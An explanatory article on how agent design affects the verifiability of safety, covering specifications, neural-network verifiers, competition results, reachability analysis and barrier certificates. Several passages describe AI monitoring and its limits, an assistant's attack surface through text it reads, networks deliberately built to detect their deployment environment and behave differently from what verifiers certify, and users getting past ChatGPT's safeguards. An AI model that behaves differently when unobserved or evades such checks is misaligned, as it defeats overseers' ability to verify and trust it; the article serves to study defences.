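# Which design choices make an AI agent's safety easier to verify

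## What is being verified, and in which kinds of agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to carry out a task. Verifying an agent's safety means gathering evidence that it will not do particular harmful things, in a form that someone else can check. How much evidence anyone can gather depends partly on the agent's design, and most agents have one of three designs. A *modular model-based agent* has separate parts that estimate the state of the world, predict how it will change and plan actions. An *end-to-end policy* is one trained neural network that maps raw inputs, such as camera images, directly to actions. A *language-model agent* is a large language model that chooses tool calls (such as requests to send an email or open a file), together with a *harness*, the ordinary software that runs the tools, stores the model's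 memory and applies permissions.

The differences are easiest to see in examples such as a warehouse robot that must stay out of a marked zone where people work and an office assistant that must not send files outside the company.

### One request through each design

Suppose a dispatcher orders the robot to carry a pallet to the loading dock, and the shortest path crosses the zone. In a modular robot, a perception part uses readings from cameras and laser scanners to estimate, for example, that the robot is at a certain point on the floor map, facing north, with a forklift four metres to its left. The *world model*, the part that predicts the results of actions, calculates where the robot would end up after each possible command. The planner compares sequences of commands, rejects those whose predicted path touches the zone, and sends the best of the rest to the motors. Even if the parts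 are neural networks, an outsider can inspect what each one passes to the next. An engineer can check the position estimate with a tape measure, and before the robot moves, a program can check whether the planned path crosses the zone.

An end-to-end robot takes in the same images, along with a code for the destination, and computes wheel speeds from them through many layers of arithmetic. The network may well contain something like a position estimate, but no one specified where it is stored or in what units. An outsider can see only the images, the wheel speeds and the long lists of numbers computed in between. Engineers accept this because end-to-end designs have other advantages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of self-driving systems, describes them as simpler, with fewer components, and closer to the way a human driver perceives and acts at once.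 It also calls their lack of interpretability a significant challenge.

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant, built on a language model, to send the budget to a colleague. The harness assembles one long text from the developer's instructions, the request and a description of each tool. The model writes a continuation, which often begins with a *chain of thought* (reasoning text that a monitor can also read) and ends in a tool call naming a function, a recipient and a file. The harness checks the call against its permissions, runs it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model writes a reply instead of another tool call. A monitor can see the recipient and the attachment before anything is sent. It is much harder to establish why the model picked that recipient, because the model is one large neural network.

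Each of these designs can be used for more than one kind of task. A developer could build the office assistant as a network that maps screenshots to mouse clicks, or as a planner working over a table of staff, files and permissions. Real systems also mix the designs. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), most deployed self-driving systems are still modular because end-to-end designs raise concerns about debugging, verification and safety guarantees. Researchers are also trying intermediate designs that keep some modules but pass more information between them, including information about uncertainty, which makes the systems somewhat less readable. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, scores candidate actions using both a language model and a learned estimate of whether the robot has the skills to carry them out. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, Dantas,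 Nowroozi and colleagues call this an implicit safety filter that lacks formal guarantees.

Comparing whole agents therefore has limited value. How easily an agent's safety can be verified depends a lot on single design choices, such as whether there is a readable position estimate between the camera and the planner, or whether the assistant's tools are a few narrow functions or a general command line.

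### From a rule to something a program can check

"Stay out of the marked zone" is a *safety property*, a statement that something bad never happens in any run. Such a property fails at an identifiable moment, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the failure. "The pallet eventually reaches the dock" has no such moment, because a robot that has not yet delivered the pallet might still do so. A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies the safety property, so researchers also need to measure usefulness. Dantas and colleagues use the *safe success rate*, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the safety property.

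The rule "send no file outside the company" fits this definition, but some rules about harm, such as "let no outsider learn what is in the file", do not, at least as statements about single runs. An innocent-looking email carries information about a secret budget figure if the assistant would have written a different email had the figure been different. Checking for this requires comparing runs in which the figure differs.

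A *specification* is the safety property written precisely enough for a program to check. For the robot, let Z be the zone on the floor map and B(t) the patch of floor beneath the robot and its load at time t. The specification is then

B(t) ∩ Z = ∅ for every t ≥ 0,

meaning that the two areas never overlap. Even this short line settles a point that the warehouse rule left open, namely that an overhanging pallet counts. For the assistant, a first attempt might read: every email with an attachment goes only to company addresses. A program can check that easily, and it is too narrow. The assistant could paste the file's text into the body of a message, or upload the file to a public web page, and still comply. Dantas and colleagues warn that a checker working from a wrong formula can return a clean verdict for an unsafe plan, which gives people confidence they should not have.

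The specification for a neural network usually has two parts, a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. In an example from *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025), the precondition describes the set of inputs that represent an autonomous system near an obstacle, and the postcondition names the action the network must avoid there. This specification covers only the network's outputs, whereas a warehouse manager cares about where the robot ends up. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, distinguishes relations between inputs and outputs from relations between inputs and outcomes. Verifying an outcome requires a description of how the system's surroundings respond.

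*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification for every input or run within stated assumptions. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property to be verified, Φ. The verifier then determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. For the robot, E would include the braking distance, the grip of the floor, the delay between camera and motor, and the largest error the sensors can make. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that engineers write E out to make the assumptions behind a proof explicit. E is the verifier's model and need not match the world model inside the agent, although Dalrymple and colleagues also call E a "world model".

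It can be easier to prove things about a whole system than about its parts. For example, engineers can state "the robot never touches a forklift" exactly, because it is a statement about positions, but no one has a formal definition of recognising a forklift in an image.

*Testing* means running the agent on chosen inputs and observing what happens. *Run-time monitoring* means using a separate program to compare the agent's actions or state with the specification while it works. Some monitors only report, while a *shield* is a checked component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues explain how the timing of a check affects what it can do. A check before execution can stop a harmful plan entirely but requires a complete plan. A check during execution can handle plans that the agent makes up as it goes, but it cannot cover actions the agent has not yet generated. A check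 after execution is useful only for auditing and learning.

How well monitoring works depends on what the monitor can observe. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines *monitorability* as the degree to which observers can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, calls an agent monitorable to the extent that overseers can catch it doing something undesirable. Researchers can measure this by provoking bad behaviour and counting how often the monitor notices. For language-model agents, the monitor is now often a second language model that reads the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both.

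An agent's *attack surface* is every point where an adversary can influence what it does. For the robot, this includes the paint on the floor, the stored map, the wireless link to the dispatcher and the images in its training data. For the assistant, it includes every email and document it reads, because these reach the model as text, just as its instructions do. Safety checks can also enlarge the surface, because verification components are open to attack too, as Dantas and colleagues point out.

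### Soundness, completeness and the trusted part

A verifier is *sound* if its "safe" verdict is always right, and *complete* if it confirms every property that is true. An incomplete verifier may keep a safe robot idle, but an unsound one may certify an unsafe robot that is then put to work. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) allows a verifier to answer "true", "false" or "unknown". A program that always answers "unknown" is therefore sound but useless, while one that always answers "true" is complete but dangerous. Many practical tools for neural networks are sound but incomplete. They calculate a range that certainly contains the network's output, and return "unknown" if that range is too wide to settle the question.

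Soundness is also harder to achieve than it looks, because a proof about the idealised network does not automatically hold for the machine that runs it. A verifier treats the network as a mathematical function of real numbers, but the chip in the robot rounds its results, so the order of operations can affect the answer. In one standard number format, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a particular deployment environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, including ones that are sound for the idealised network. They designed these networks as deliberate attacks on a known environment, so the result does not mean that honestly trained networks often diverge in this way.

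Verifiers can also contain bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark, now part of the yearly competition for these tools, in which every specification is false by design and the counterexamples are hard to find. A tool that reports "safe" on any of these problems is probably faulty.

The *trusted part* of a safety guarantee is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including number formats, chips and verification tools. Every guarantee depends on a specification that someone wrote, a model of the environment, and some components that nobody has proved correct. If an engineer proves that the planner avoids the zone whenever the position estimate is accurate to ten centimetres, then perception is in the trusted part, and the proof guarantees avoidance only when the estimate is that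 accurate.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the harness of a small language-model agent and gives an unusually explicit list of what must be trusted for the proof to hold. Moon and Varshney trust the written policy, the definitions that link their abstract model to the running program, the verifier and its compiler, and a short piece of connecting code. They also assume that the agent can affect the outside world only through the harness. They do not need to trust the language model, because the proof allows it to request any action that the harness recognises. A failed proof shows up before deployment. The remaining risks after deployment are that an action bypasses the harness or that the policy does not capture what its writers meant.

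The size of the trusted part matters because a fault anywhere in it can void the guarantee without raising an alarm. People have to examine this part by other means, which is easier when it is small. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program which checks finished proofs can be just a few hundred lines long, and that people then need not read the proof itself. The environment model is rarely so easy to examine. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proven property holds in the real world over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a robot makes ten decisions a second, and its environment model has a one-in-a-million chance of error at each, this lower bound falls to about 75 per cent over an eight-hour shift of 288,000 steps.

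### What each kind of evidence covers

Proof is the strongest evidence, followed by a statistical bound, then a test result, then a monitor's verdict. Moon and Varshney give a principle for ranking evidence this way, based on how many situations a guarantee covers. It may cover only the inputs someone tried, a stated distribution of inputs, or every possible value. Dalrymple and colleagues use a finer scale, from 0 to 10. Improvised tests are at level 1, and automated searches for failures are in the middle. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is zero for a full proof. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof.

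A proof covers every run that its assumptions allow, but it doesn't cover requirements missing from the specification or anything the environment model gets wrong. Some proofs also cover only a fixed number of steps, so a robot proved safe for the next hundred moves may still enter a forbidden zone on the 101st.

A statistical bound covers a distribution of situations, up to a stated probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver stepping in. The usual 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate is about three per million miles. Concluding that it probably fails less than once per million miles would be generous, because a car that averaged exactly one failure per million miles would still have about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million without failing. The larger weakness is that the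 bound holds only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may start to behave more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them. Adversaries are a worse problem because they look for precisely the inputs that were rare in the sample.

A single failed test is enough to show that an agent is unsafe, but passing tests doesn't show that it is safe on inputs nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, and that users got around its safeguards within a day.

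A monitor's verdict covers only one run up to the present, and only the kinds of trouble the monitor can recognise. But it applies to the real deployment rather than a model or sample of it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) ranks run-time monitors above probabilistic bounds and below proofs on its five-level scale. Rankings that put monitors last differ from this one mostly in what they count as a monitor. In the paper, a monitor is a program that enforces an exact rule on the live system. If someone has proved that the program works and that no action can bypass it, the result is close to a proof about the agent and monitor together. A monitor can also be a language model that reads another model's transcript and judges whether it is harmless. Its verdicts have an error rate that has to be measured by testing, and the measurement may not hold for the next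 agent it watches.

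## What can be proved about a neural network that chooses the actions?

Researchers can prove statements about a neural network's individual decisions if the network has few inputs or the statement covers only small changes to those inputs. Each statement has the form described above: for every input in a set X, the output lies in an allowed set Y. A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y, and proves the statement by showing that none exists.

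### The aircraft collision networks

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. In an early prototype, 45 neural networks that need less than three megabytes of memory replaced a two-gigabyte table of advice. Each network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers and takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

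Certifiers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a fault could still lie between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented Reluplex, a verifier that could rule out such faults, and used it to check ten properties. One property was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for all 42 relevant networks in just under eight hours. Another was that the "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.

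Some of the properties were false. One network gave advice inconsistent with the original table, a fault that engineers had also seen in simulations and planned to fix by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict. All these results concern only the advice. They do not show whether aircraft that follow it stay apart, because that depends on how the aircraft move over many steps.

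Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* illustrates the difficulty by encoding logic puzzles as neural networks. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, and the network gives a certain output only if the variables solve the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. Three of the tools in 2025 solved all 100 of the benchmark's problems, which had up to 100 variables.

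### Bounds and branches

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies an *activation function* to the total. Verifiers work best on networks that use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The rest of the network is linear arithmetic, which *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes as straightforward to handle with standard methods. ReLU is harder to handle because it bends at zero.

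Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y ≤ 1.5. The bound holds because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which is never more than 1, but a verifier has to prove the bound by calculation.

*Bound propagation* computes the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. Their sum, y, therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5, because the calculation allows both neurons to equal 1 at the same time, even though h₁ is positive only when x₁ > x₂ and h₂ only when x₂ > x₁.

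*Branch-and-bound* divides the problem into cases and calculates new bounds for each:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₂ − x₁ is never positive, so h₂ = 0. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 1, so y = h₁ ≤ 1.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0 by the same reasoning, and y = h₂ ≤ 1.

Every input belongs to at least one of these cases, so y ≤ 1 everywhere, which proves y ≤ 1.5. The program has to apply each case's condition to the whole network. If it recorded only that h₁ is active, it would still allow h₂ to be as high as 1 and could again prove only y ≤ 2. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this weakness of simple splitting and a 2021 method, β-CROWN, that addresses it by using the conditions when it calculates the bounds.

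The number of cases can grow very quickly. Suppose y is the sum of the outputs of ten copies of the little network, each with its own two inputs. The ten signs are independent, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, and each further copy doubles the number. In general, n ReLU neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases. One ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

Verifiers avoid most of these cases by stopping work on a branch as soon as its bounds show whether the property holds there. With ten copies, plain ranges give y ≤ 20, and each split lowers the bound by 1. Proving y ≤ 15 therefore takes five splits along every path, or 32 cases, while proving y ≤ 11 takes nine, or 512 cases. A property that a network satisfies by a wide margin thus takes far fewer cases to prove than one it only just satisfies. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting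 about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to avoid splitting the rest.

Tighter bounds also reduce the number of splits needed. The leading tools calculate straight-line limits that depend on the inputs, instead of a plain range. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up, and the tools have to split again. Which neuron they split then makes a large difference to the running time, according to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026). Graphics processors also help, because they can calculate bounds for many cases at once.

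### What verifiers could settle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of a yearly competition for verifiers, in which thirteen tools took part. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN from the University of Illinois, settled 94 per cent of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 92 per cent. Researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

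These totals slightly overstate performance, because nearly a third of the problems concern one very small type of text classifier. Without those problems, the winner's share is 91 per cent. Much of the success comes from branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that calculates bounds but never branches, proved 544 properties, just over a quarter as many as the winner.

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, most in a few seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for the threshold property, though on different hardware. Results elsewhere were more mixed. The table gives a selection of Ladner and colleagues' figures for α,β-CROWN. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and the third column counts the inputs that can vary.

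| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway, using generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Computing functions of two numbers (lattice networks) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
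| Classifying small photographs with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

A network's size alone is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer (the type of network behind language models), yet α,β-CROWN settled every problem about it, partly because some of those problems let only one pixel change. The transformer and CIFAR-100 problem sets also leave out easy problems, so the shares solved there understate what the tool can do on ordinary images.

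Verification tools sometimes report proofs that are doubtful or wrong. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than any other tool. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. In other parts of the competition, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, NNV, reported 190 proofs on 200 CIFAR-100 problems, and the organisers counted 19 of them as wrong after allowing for tiny rounding differences. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that can be checked.

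### Design choices that make proofs easier

Networks with few inputs are easier to verify because the verifier can split the input set into smaller boxes. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs gives 32 boxes, and fewer neurons can switch between active and inactive within a smaller box. Doing the same with 3,072 pixel values would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The lattice networks in the table are an extreme example, with only two inputs and as many as 67 million parameters. But most of those parameters are zeros that the benchmark's designer added to fit the networks into a standard format.

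Small networks are easier to verify because they have fewer neurons to split, but the number of neurons that can switch within the input set matters most. That number depends partly on how the developer writes the network down. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. A simple way to do this is to replace a plain connection with two neurons that both switch at zero, using the identity z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). In 2025, the verifier α,β-CROWN settled 78 per cent of the ReluSplitter problems, and the runner-up settled 35 per cent. Removing needless switching neurons should make a network easier to verify, and a developer who can simplify a controller far enough may be able to replace it with rules that people can read.

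ReLU itself also helps, because it is *piecewise linear*, or made up of straight pieces. Once a verifier has fixed which piece applies to each neuron, the whole network is linear and no approximation remains. Smooth functions, such as softmax in transformers, stay curved however many pieces the verifier splits them into, so some approximation remains. The benchmark's designers cut their transformers down to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make them verifiable at all.

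A network whose function is made of straight pieces can still be hard to verify if the function jumps between them. The competition includes networks for recognising traffic signs whose neurons output only −1 or +1. In 2026 no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. A likely reason is that a tiny change in the input can switch such a neuron from one value to the other.

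Engineers can avoid this by giving a network *bounded sensitivity*, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. In the two-input example, changing each input by at most δ changes y by at most 2δ. At the midpoint, where both inputs are 0.5, y is 0. Every other allowed input differs from the midpoint by at most 0.5 in each coordinate, so calculating the output at this one point is enough to prove that y ≤ 1 everywhere. A good limit can be hard to find. Adding up the largest possible change in each neuron gives 4δ instead of 2δ, which again proves only that y ≤ 2. It therefore helps to design or train the network so that an easily calculated limit is close to the true one.

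### Training for verifiability, and its price

Ordinary training adjusts a network until it gives the right answers on a set of examples. *Certified training* also calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a small box of inputs around each example, and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. A verifier can prove more about the resulting network.

The best measurements of how much accuracy is lost in exchange for a guarantee come from image recognition. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, after certified training with the strongest current methods. When the guarantee covered changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in every colour value, the network classified 83.5 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer was right and would stay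 the same under any allowed change. When the guarantee covered changes of up to 8 steps, these figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90 per cent of the same images right, so a guarantee against changes that people would hardly notice greatly reduces accuracy.

A wider network for the 2-step guarantee was more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but the verifier proved a smaller share of images safe, at 60.3 per cent. The wider network may be as robust as the narrower one, because the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image more often, on 14.3 per cent of images compared with 6.6 per cent. If all the unresolved images were safe, the safe share would be 74.6 per cent for the wider network and 72.6 per cent for the narrower one. A developer who needs proofs would still have to choose the narrower network, although it is less accurate.

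Verifying a controller with a few inputs does not necessarily require a similar loss of performance. Katz and colleagues verified networks that other engineers had already trained for ACAS Xu, and they note that the network approach can sometimes outperform the table it replaced.

### Why pixels and text are harder

Size is the more obvious obstacle to verifying a network that acts on camera images or text. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times the size of VGG16, the largest network in the competition. It is also a transformer, and the competition's transformers with thousands of variable inputs had fewer than 80,000 parameters. The time needed to verify ACAS Xu fell from hours to seconds in nine years, so these limits will probably rise.

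Nobody can say precisely which inputs a property should cover, and faster verifiers will not solve that problem. For example, there is no formal definition of which images show a person in the warehouse robot's marked zone. Researchers instead verify properties over sets of inputs they can define, but these sets differ from the intended one in important ways.

The most common substitute is a small box around a known image, as in the figures on certified training. A proof then covers only slight changes to that image, not the next image the camera records. Boxes based on physical movement can be even smaller. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 problems in 2026, but any real robot shakes its camera far more than the benchmark allows.

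Another approach is to replace the camera with a generative model, a second neural network that produces images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes a controller that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its designers joined the image generator to the controller and verified them as one network. The combined network has only four inputs, which verifiers can handle easily: the aircraft's distance from the line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The property can also be stated in terms of the aircraft's real position on the taxiway rather than pixels. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and would not cover a wet taxiway at dusk if the generator never produces one. Engineers therefore have to trust the generator as well.

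Text poses the same problem in a different form. Changing a sentence means replacing letters or words, so there is no obvious box around it. The competition's small text classifiers come from safeNLP, a benchmark with two tasks, one of which is recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Its designers produced many rewordings of each sentence, partly with a language model, and used another model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They then took the smallest box that contained all the versions and asked whether the classifier gave the right answer throughout it. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems and found counterexamples to 61 per cent of them. Some of those counterexamples may be points in the box that correspond to no sentence. A rewording that the designers did not think of may also lie outside the box, where a proof does not apply. The proofs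 cover only the classifier, so the much larger model that turns text into the 30 numbers remains unverified.

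## What can be proved once the network acts on the world again and again?

Each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one, so a proof about a whole run has to combine the controller with a model of its surroundings. Researchers can prove safety for runs of any length if a few numbers describe the situation and known equations describe how it changes. Larger systems need some special structure for such a proof.

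### Why good decisions can add up to an unsafe run

Suppose the warehouse robot drives along an aisle, and x is its distance in metres to the right of the centre line (negative to the left). Marked zones begin one metre from the line on both sides, so |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe. Proving that the robot's network always steers towards the centre line would not prove that the robot is safe, because it could correct too strongly. If each correction is 2.2 times the offset, an offset of 0.1 becomes −0.12, then 0.144, and the robot enters a zone on the thirteenth step.

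The proofs about ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision system, have the same gap. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether following the system's advice keeps aircraft apart. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that turns as soon as the system advises it to, and another that flies straight at constant speed. They counted the two aircraft as colliding if they were at the same height and within 500 feet of each other. Starting from every such state, they worked backwards, one second at a time, through the states that could have come before.

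To keep the search finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, headings and speeds before passing them to the networks. They only had to run the networks on a finite list of inputs, so the networks' size hardly mattered. Some paths led back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system first becomes active. With finer rounding, they found starting points from which the original, unrounded system also allows a collision. They could prove the rounded system safe only by restricting the speed of the aircraft that receives the advice.

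### Calculating every state the system could reach

*Reachability analysis* calculates all the states a system could be in after each step. Let R₀ be the set of starting states and F(x, d) the state that follows x under a disturbance d, with the controller's action already included. Then

Rₖ₊₁ = { F(x, d) : x in Rₖ, d any allowed disturbance }.

The system is safe for n steps if none of the sets R₀ to Rₙ contains an unsafe state. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) also defines the states reachable during an interval of time, which matters because a robot could pass through the corner of an unsafe zone between two steps.

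The exact sets soon take on complicated shapes, so most tools enclose them in simple ones, such as boxes. An enclosing box includes states that the system cannot reach, and the tool carries these into the next step as if they were reachable. Engineers call the resulting buildup of error the *wrapping effect*. Suppose each step turns the state by 45 degrees around a central point, and the tool stores every set as an upright square. The smallest upright square that can hold a square turned by 45 degrees has twice its area. After eight steps the real set is back where it started, but the calculated set has 2⁸ = 256 times its area.

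Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured this growth for a simulated rover steered by a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. They calculated the starting states from which the rover might hit an obstacle, using both NNV, a tool that works with simple shapes, and their own method, which works on a grid of points. For a half-second run, NNV's set was 1.86 times as large as theirs. For a 2.5-second run, it was 3.17 times as large, so NNV would rule out many starting states that are in fact safe.

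The drawback of grids is that the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points in each direction, the rover's two coordinates and heading need a million points. When Lin and colleagues added time as a fourth dimension, the grid had 100 million points, and calculating the network's bounds on them took about half an hour. Ten dimensions would need 10²⁰ points.

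### A region the robot cannot leave

Reachability analysis of n steps normally covers only those n steps. A proof for runs of any length needs a region that the system cannot leave once inside.

Suppose the robot now corrects a tenth of its offset at each step, while the uneven floor pushes it sideways by up to five centimetres:

xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + dₖ, with |dₖ| ≤ 0.05.

If the robot starts within 0.2 metres of the centre line, it is within 0.23 metres after one step, 0.257 after two and 0.281 after three. These limits keep growing, so step-by-step analysis never finishes, but they never pass 0.5. A robot that starts within 0.5 metres of the centre line stays within 0.5 metres forever, because if |x| ≤ 0.5, the next offset is at most 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

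For a general disturbance bound δ, a region of radius r works if 0.9r + δ ≤ r, so the smallest such region has radius 10δ. When the bound reaches 0.1, this region touches the marked zones and the argument fails. If the bound is any larger, the robot really is unsafe. For example, a steady push of 0.12 metres to one side would carry it towards an offset of 1.2 metres.

Errors in the model of the robot's motion have the same effect as disturbances. If the model's prediction can be off by another centimetre at each step, the region must be ten centimetres wider on each side. A controller that corrects half of the offset at each step needs a radius of only 2δ, which leaves much more room for model errors.

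### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* is a function whose values prove that a system starting in a safe region never reaches an unsafe one. In its simplest form, the function B gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x. This puts all the starting states inside the region where B is zero or negative.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x. This keeps the unsafe states outside that region.
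- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(F(x, d)) ≤ 0 for every allowed disturbance d. This means that no single step leads out of the region.

For the robot, B(x) = |x| − 0.5 meets all three if the robot starts within half a metre of the centre line. A verifier has to check only one step, because the state after that step meets the requirement for taking the next.

A *control barrier function* adapts this idea to a system whose actions are still open. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use the usual version for continuous motion, in which positive values are safe. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under the action u, the function h must satisfy the following condition wherever h(x) ≥ 0:

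∇h(x)·f(x) + max over u of ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here ∇h(x) describes how h changes as the state changes, so the first two terms give the fastest rate at which any allowed action can raise h. The function α satisfies α(0) = 0 and increases with its input. At the edge of the region, where h = 0, at least one allowed action must therefore keep h from falling. Further inside, h may fall, but only at a limited rate.

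This condition shows that a safe action exists in every state, but not that a particular network outputs it. To prove a network safe, a verifier has to replace the maximum with the network's own action.

### Guessing a certificate and checking it

Finding a certificate is usually harder than checking one, so it makes sense to let an unreliable method propose a certificate and a reliable method check it. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure when the certificate is itself a neural network. A training program adjusts this network until it meets the conditions at sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole state space for a state that violates them. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists.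 If time runs out first, it remains unknown whether the system is safe.

In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) train the controllers and the certificates together, for teams of robots and lines of vehicles. They begin with 30,000 sampled states and add 20 slightly altered copies of each counterexample, for up to 100 rounds. Their verifier uses a learned model of the motion that advances in short time steps, so they make the conditions stricter by a margin that has one part that grows with the length of the time step and another that grows with the model's error. They measure that error only at the points of a grid, so the guarantee depends on the assumption that the error is no larger between those points.

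The proposer can also be a language model. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), one example is a system with two state variables that starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and the function W(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside a circle of radius 1. That left four statements to prove:

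- The controller's actions stay within their limits.
- W is at least zero at every starting state.
- W is negative at every unsafe state.
- W is rising everywhere on the circle, so the system cannot cross it from the inside.

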